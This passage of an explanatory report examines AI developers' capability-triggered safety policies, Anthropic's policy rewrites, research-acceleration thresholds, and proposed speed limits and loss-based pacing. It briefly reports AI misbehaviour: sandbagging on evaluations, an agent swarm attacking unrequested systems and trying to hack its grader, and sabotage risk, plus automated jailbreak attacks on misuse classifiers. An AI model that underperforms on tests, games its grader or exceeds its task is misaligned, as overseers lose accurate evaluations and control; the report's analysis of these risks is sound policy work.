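| 12 | 99.9 | The safeguards are ready just before the model reaches the threshold |

With these numbers, preparing early helps more than testing often. The developer could shrink the buffer by 1.5 units by halving the interval between tests, or by 4.5 units by halving the lead time.

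Now suppose capability grows at two units a month and the developer doesn't realise it. The model reaches 100 after about six months, but the safeguards won't be ready until month 12. The developer must then stop for six months or continue without the safeguards. A halt condition therefore matters most when the developer has misjudged the speed of progress.

The commitment contains no date, but the buffer depends on a forecast of how fast capability will grow. The formula also assumes that growth is steady and that tests are accurate. If capability can jump between models, or if a test can underestimate it by five units, the developer needs a larger buffer.

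### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests every three months and set a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

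How long this buffer lasted depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy includes a hypothetical example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes just under ten months. If as much as three months passed before the next test, the developer would have just under seven months left to build safeguards. If two years of that growth happened in one, the whole buffer would last less than five months.

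The sixfold buffer was more precise than Anthropic's tests could support. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

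Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, supported by informal estimates of how its abilities would grow. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six for improvements made after a model's initial training. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

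That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss a capability. But a longer interval calls for a larger buffer. With the ninefold growth rate and the old sixfold buffer, waiting six months between tests would leave less than four months to build safeguards. Anthropic stopped specifying the buffer when it lengthened the interval, so outsiders could no longer use a published figure to check whether the warning would come early enough.

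### The case for waiting until a model is close

The main attraction of a capability trigger is that it costs little while the danger is remote. The manufacturer with a 42% target has to start replacing furnaces now, whereas a developer whose models are far below the biological threshold mostly has to pay for tests. If the capability never arrives, nobody has paid for safeguards against it or given up a useful model. The formula limits this advantage because it includes the time needed to prepare. In the invented example, the developer must start spending on safeguards at least nine months before its models reach the threshold.

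As the primer's compromise shows, people can also agree on the rule while disagreeing about when it will matter. Agreeing on it lets them do practical work together. Test designers know which capability to look for, and managers can plan hiring around a specific set of safeguards. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky also hopes that developers will compete to build better safeguards if they cannot release powerful models without them.

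A trigger also lets developers match safeguards to the danger. A model that can help build a weapon needs filters for that subject and good security, but can still write software or explain photosynthesis. A general ceiling on capability would restrict all these uses.

### What has to be true for it to work

The structure works only if developers can name the dangerous capability in advance. They have done this reasonably well for biological weapons, although words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" still leave a lot to judgement. Other dangers are harder to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because it cannot fully study the danger without classified information. A capability-triggered commitment gives no protection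 against a capability that nobody thought to list or knows how to measure.

Tests also have to detect the capability before it does harm. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Tests can also overestimate a model that has memorised similar questions. That mistake costs money and delays a useful product, but a missed capability could leave the public without protection, so developers have good reason to tolerate some false alarms.

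Developers must be able to build the safeguards in the time available. The formula assumes a known lead time, which is reasonable for hiring security staff but much less so for unsolved research. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and that there was no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. If the lead time is unknown, a developer can't show that any buffer is large enough, so it can only start early and be prepared to stop.

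The remaining assumption is that a developer will stop if its safeguards aren't ready, and competition makes this doubtful. Anthropic makes a serious argument against pausing alone, that a careful developer that stops may lose its influence while less careful ones continue. But this applies whenever a rival is close behind, which is also when a developer is most likely to be moving too fast for its own safeguards. In the invented example, the company had to halt for six months when growth doubled. A company unwilling to do that would need to build its safeguards well before its tests showed they were needed.

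## What happened when AI models approached the thresholds?

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company's policy at the time required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that could significantly help people with modest resources and expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had the capability, but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

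### Biological weapons: safeguards before a finding

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its policy had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

That is a company's account of its own success, but Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, gave a plausible explanation for it. Protecting a model against jailbreaks takes work from many teams that have other priorities. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the product, other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers block, and partners who sell the model on their own platforms run the same protections. A published rule gave them all a shared reason to do the work. Karnofsky was less sure that this particular goal deserved so much of the company's effort.

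Someone also has to check that safeguards keep working after a trigger requires them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. That month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear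 weapons, which is lower than its critical capability level.

In February, Anthropic was still unsure whether its models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks published in September, the company judged that this model could. The safeguards therefore came at least nine months before the finding that was supposed to trigger them.

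### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says its models were in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong argument that the biological risk was low or that it was high.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer use the results to argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high.

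Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive trial and still found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the pace of recent releases as one model every two months. If a developer kept that pace and a trial took eight months, the results would describe a model four releases old. A finding of no danger would be weak evidence about the newest model, and a finding of danger might come after the public had already been exposed to it for months.

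Anthropic and OpenAI responded by reversing the burden of proof:

*Original rule: if C ≥ K, then S ≥ R.*

*Rule in practice: if the developer cannot show that C < K, then S ≥ R.*

Under the second rule, uncertainty makes a developer act sooner. That works well when the safeguards are affordable, as they were here, because a false alarm only wastes some money and causes some requests to be wrongly blocked. The rule is much harder to accept when it requires a halt, because a developer that cannot rule out a capability might have to stop for years, even if its models turn out not to have it.

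Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it acknowledged that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for joint action.

A similar problem is appearing at the higher biological threshold, which concerns new weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence, from an exercise that gave 32 participants 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

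Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. He also asks what result would have changed the decision. Without an answer, the rise from 8.4 to 15 days shows that models are becoming more useful, but not how close they are to the threshold.

### AI research: a threshold that became hard to rule out

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that speed up AI research, because AI could then improve so quickly that every other danger on the list would arrive before anyone was ready.

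Until February 2026, the next threshold in this area was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

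Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed this lower threshold, which had become hard to rule out. The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously described its more advanced AI research threshold this way, and that the company no longer promised an affirmative case.

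Anthropic published its first Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from all its models, alongside the new policy. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

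In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Suppose, as a simplification, that capabilities rise by 10 points a year, 5 from better research and 5 from more computing power. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the research contribution rises to 10 points and the total to 15, which is only 1.5 times the original rate.

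Testing individual models became less useful here too. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

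Much of the argument therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic's successive models were improving. The company said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

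METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

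*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, for which its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

| Estimated pace, compared with the earlier rate | Basis |
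|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Anthropic's public report, August 2026 |
| Just under 2 times, possibly more | The private version of that report |
| 1.97 times | METR's calculation from figures in the private version |
| About 2 times | METR's own assessment, November 2026 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The range in METR's assessment, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate when it included other companies' models |

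The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the range of 1.1 to 2.9, so these figures cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Outsiders are also unlikely to produce better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

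### Two findings in two days

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the model had met the threshold.

The second statement appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner reports that Anthropic said it had based the finding on its expectations for later models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on the performance of its existing models.

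The two statements are compatible because a developer can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to this, and METR (2026) also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect the pace of progress across its models to double. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

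It makes sense to count expectations toward this threshold, because a forecast may be the only warning that comes early enough. Benchmarks show that models are improving faster only after the research behind the improvement is finished. Anthropic warned in its original filing on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

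But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of the redactions. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

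Mowshowitz objected to the system card, arguing that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met, given METR's estimate a few days earlier. In practice, the disagreement made less difference than it might have done under the old policy, because the new one does not require a halt at this threshold. Instead, Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects to protect its models against the most capable attackers;
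- record all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems;
- assess systematically whether its models behave as it intends;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined;
- describe its progress in Risk Reports, which outside experts review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for much of the rest. The company's two commitments to delay development could now become relevant, but each also depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination.

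In an earlier assessment of the new policy, Mowshowitz complained that these measures did not address the main danger. Better security makes a model harder to steal and better records make misconduct easier to detect, but neither slows the improvement in capabilities that makes this threshold dangerous.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic removed the broader halt condition on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

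Anthropic gave three connected reasons. The zone of ambiguity had weakened its public case that the risks were serious. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in AI safety. Some of the safeguards its old policy required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

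In place of the halt condition, Anthropic now relies heavily on publishing its reasoning. A Risk Report covers every model the company has released, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must explain the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose when it has departed from safeguards it described earlier.

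Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and omitted information readers would need to judge the risk. In April, it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review. The trust had not requested one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, though METR reviewed the section on automated research.

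Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it. One of his main arguments was that the old halt condition distorted Anthropic's judgement, and that the company could be more honest about danger if it no longer had to stop. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds might force the company to stop work, at enormous cost. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he described great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track.

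Karnofsky also argued that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. In his view, the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks had been such a target, but the higher levels had left staff choosing between desperate long shots and ordinary incremental work. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably come while the evidence was still ambiguous, so other developers would treat it as an opportunity to get ahead.

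Karnofsky helped design this kind of commitment, and his criticism of it is serious. But he also works for the company that the change freed from a burdensome promise, and pressure to find that a model is safe could instead be a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether it is.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the company uses only internally.

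Williams and Freund approve only in part, because they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies may weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that believes only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

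Mowshowitz thinks the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. No test result automatically blocks a release. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it judges its own argument. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. The commitments to delay also don't cover the situation Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz fears that without a promise to pause, Anthropic will not maintain the practical ability to pause.

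Much of this dispute depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. Williams and Freund already thought that unlikely, so they think less was lost when the policy changed. But even a promise that a company might break has some value, because breaking it publicly is embarrassing and forces the company to explain itself. Under the new policy, Anthropic can release a model it considers risky and still comply, provided it publishes its reasons.

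### Which problems would remain without competitors?

Imagining a developer that follows the same rules but has no rivals is one way to separate the faults of capability triggers from the effects of competition.

Even a developer without rivals would struggle to anticipate and define some of the dangers. Biological weapons were specific enough for companies to build suitable protections before they were sure they needed them. Anthropic had much more trouble with AI research, where it kept revising its threshold. In February, it also dropped cyber operations from its policy, although these had never had a formal threshold. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

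A developer without competitors could wait eight months for a laboratory trial before releasing its next model, so the results would no longer be out of date when they arrived. But it would still run out of tasks hard enough to test its models, and it would still have to decide how much weight to give an ambiguous result.

In practice, competition matters most for safeguards. Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections while continuing to release models, but some of the security needed for higher levels does not yet exist. A developer without competitors could take longer to build it, while one with close competitors has to finish it before they catch up, go on without it or give up its lead.

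Competition is also Anthropic's main argument against promising to stop. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. The capability that its safety policy treats as a warning is therefore also central to its business plan. Even a monopolist would lose revenue during a halt, so some of the pressure Karnofsky described would remain as long as the company judged its own models.

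The record does not show how a developer behaves when a halt condition applies. Anthropic said in February that it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause while others moved ahead, and it changed the rule before facing one. A rule that bound all developers would resolve Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but a regulator would still have to decide whether an estimate of about 2, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, meant that a company had crossed a threshold of 2.

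## Why are AI developers now proposing dates and speed limits?

A safety buffer protects people only if the developer can build its safeguards before its models outgrow the buffer. In the invented example, the safeguards were about six months late because capability grew twice as fast as expected. The developer could have avoided this by starting work on the safeguards before any test result required them, or by slowing the development of its models. In 2026, leading developers began experimenting with early work on safeguards and arguing publicly for slower development.

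Their ideas use time in three different ways:

- A dated safeguard goal is a target to have a particular safeguard working by a calendar date, whatever models can do by then.
- A speed limit makes a developer wait for a fixed period before it uses a new model to help build the next one.
- A limit on a measured quantity stops developers from training models past a chosen score until safety work reaches a milestone.

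Speed limits and limits on a measured quantity are forms of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards and oversight can keep up. Dated safeguard goals do not restrict capabilities.

### Dated safeguard goals

The main example is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic set the first goals in February 2026, the month in which it dropped its broader halt condition. On 19 October it listed five open goals:

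- by 15 December 2026, publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies;
- by 1 January 2027, build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks;
- by 1 January 2027, keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats;
- by 15 January 2027, publish policy options for limiting the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to;
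- by 1 July 2027, complete a strong majority of the items on an internal list of security improvements.

Anthropic calls the goals a "forcing function" for work that spans many departments, and thinks its Responsible Scaling Policy had the same effect on the ASL-3 safeguards.

The dates also fit Anthropic's forecast that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then. Some of the acceleration may have come early. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, seven weeks before its record-keeping goal was due and almost eight months before its security goal was due.

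Anthropic also keeps an archive, *Previous goals*, of goals that it has finished, changed or dropped. The outcomes below come from the roadmap and this archive.

| Goal | Original target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had begun two |
| Report on how to change its data retention rules | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
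| Finish the first phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly" achieved |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all outside participants in its reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

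The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with people who had tried to do the same for rewards between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the reward programmes had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had said in February how it would do so, and it published enough numbers for outsiders to see what it meant by "completed".

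Anthropic postponed the security prototype by four and a half months so that the same people could work on its long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more good sooner. That is a defensible reason to move a date, and it may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic was changing a deadline that it was responsible for meeting.

Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its deadline. The company had kept the constitution public and assessed its models against it, but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic has not yet set another dated goal for alignment, the work of making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord.

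All these goals are public but non-binding. Anthropic says they are subject to change, though it will "strive to avoid" weakening them simply because it can't carry them out. It redacts parts of the public version and shares the full text with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A missed date could therefore embarrass the company in front of its staff, but it wouldn't stop the company from training or releasing a model.

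### The argument for slowing down

Early safeguards help less if models keep improving faster than anyone planned. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must also improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

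The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The agents did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

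People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks that made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about systems that can. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

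The value of a slowdown depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will carry over to more capable ones. If they do, a slowdown gives safety researchers more time to learn things that will still be useful. If the worst faults appear only in stronger models, researchers will spend some of the extra time studying the wrong problems, much as they would have in a 2023 slowdown. Even then, developers could use the time to improve security and monitoring, which depend less on understanding the next model.

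Amodei's September plan asked companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. It also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states, but it did not ask anyone to stop training models.

### A wait before each new model helps build the next

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises its provisions in the industry newsletter *AI*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's release or training. Models that reached capability thresholds would also be blocked if their safety and security had not improved to match their capabilities, which would turn the familiar if-then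 commitment into law.

The outline also includes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so safety and security teams can use the model immediately. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow longer over time.

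A simple calculation shows when such a wait would matter. Suppose that work on each model cannot begin until the wait for the previous one has ended:

*New models per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)*

| Wait | Models per year if each takes 60 days to build | Models per year if each takes 10 days to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.2 |
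| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

If each new model takes 60 days, roughly the recent pace of releases, a 14-day wait cuts the number of new models by about a fifth. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If AI became so good at research that a new model took only ten days, the same wait would cut the number by more than half. The wait therefore has little effect now and would have the most during a runaway, which Amodei wants it to prevent. But it limits only how often models improve, so a developer could still make each improvement larger.

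Someone also has to decide which research counts as making models more capable. A team that teaches a model to find security flaws may also be teaching it to write better code. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for another form of pacing, a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to evade it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exclude real capabilities research. A waiting period that exempts safety work needs a definition at least as hard to evade.

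Outsiders need information from inside the company to check either rule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these figures.

These forms of pacing require different amounts of preparation. A waiting period requires a definition of a new frontier model, a list of permitted uses and a way to track the time. A cap on computing power requires auditors who can see how a company uses it. A capability threshold requires good tests and an agreed standard for safeguards, and developers have struggled to produce both. Legislators could begin with a waiting period and add the other two as the methods improve. They would eventually have to add those rules, because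 a developer can complete the waiting period without learning whether its model is safe.

Along with the wait, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. The pause works like a halt condition, though the company had not committed to it in advance and can end it at any time. It is still evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are also moving to safety work.

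### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist wants limits based on pretraining loss, which developers can measure directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens behaviour that earns good feedback. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better.

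*Loss = the average of −ln(the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)*

*Perplexity = e^loss*

If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. If the probability rises to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22 and the perplexity to 1.25. Each measure can be calculated from the other, and people in this debate use the terms almost interchangeably.

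A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Loss falls when developers use more computing power in pretraining and also when they use it more efficiently, so the limit covers both.

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Progress that now takes one year would have taken about seven years at the old rate. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount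 of text.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In symbols, with L for a model's loss, K for the limit, M for the quality of monitoring and m for the milestone:

*If loss would fall below the limit, monitoring must reach the milestone first: if L < K, then M ≥ m.*

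The proposal has the same structure as OpenAI's rule for biological weapons. Although people call it a speed limit, it sets no date or rate. Developers could cross the limit only once monitoring reached the milestone, whether that took a day or ten years.

A loss limit is easier to measure than a capability threshold. A developer has to judge from tests whether a model can "meaningfully" help a novice, but it can calculate loss to three decimal places and see the limit coming months ahead. However, nobody can say which dangerous abilities come with a given loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki also doesn't say who would decide whether a company had complied. The other half of the rule depends on a monitoring milestone that no one has yet specified.

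### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

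| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason through problems. A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3, the most capable model in the table, and blocked GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

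These comparisons come from a period when pretraining hardly improved. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Pretraining has since been improving quickly again, so a limit on loss could slow developers considerably in 2027, even though it would have had very little effect in 2024.

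In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would escape such a limit. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date, which separates improvement in pretraining from other improvement. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

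If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, and there is good reason to expect a weaker effect, because developers in the sample were free to improve both stages of training, while developers under a cap would focus on the stage it didn't restrict.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z would assign a probability of zero to any text containing it. Its loss would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, such as an unusual choice of training data.

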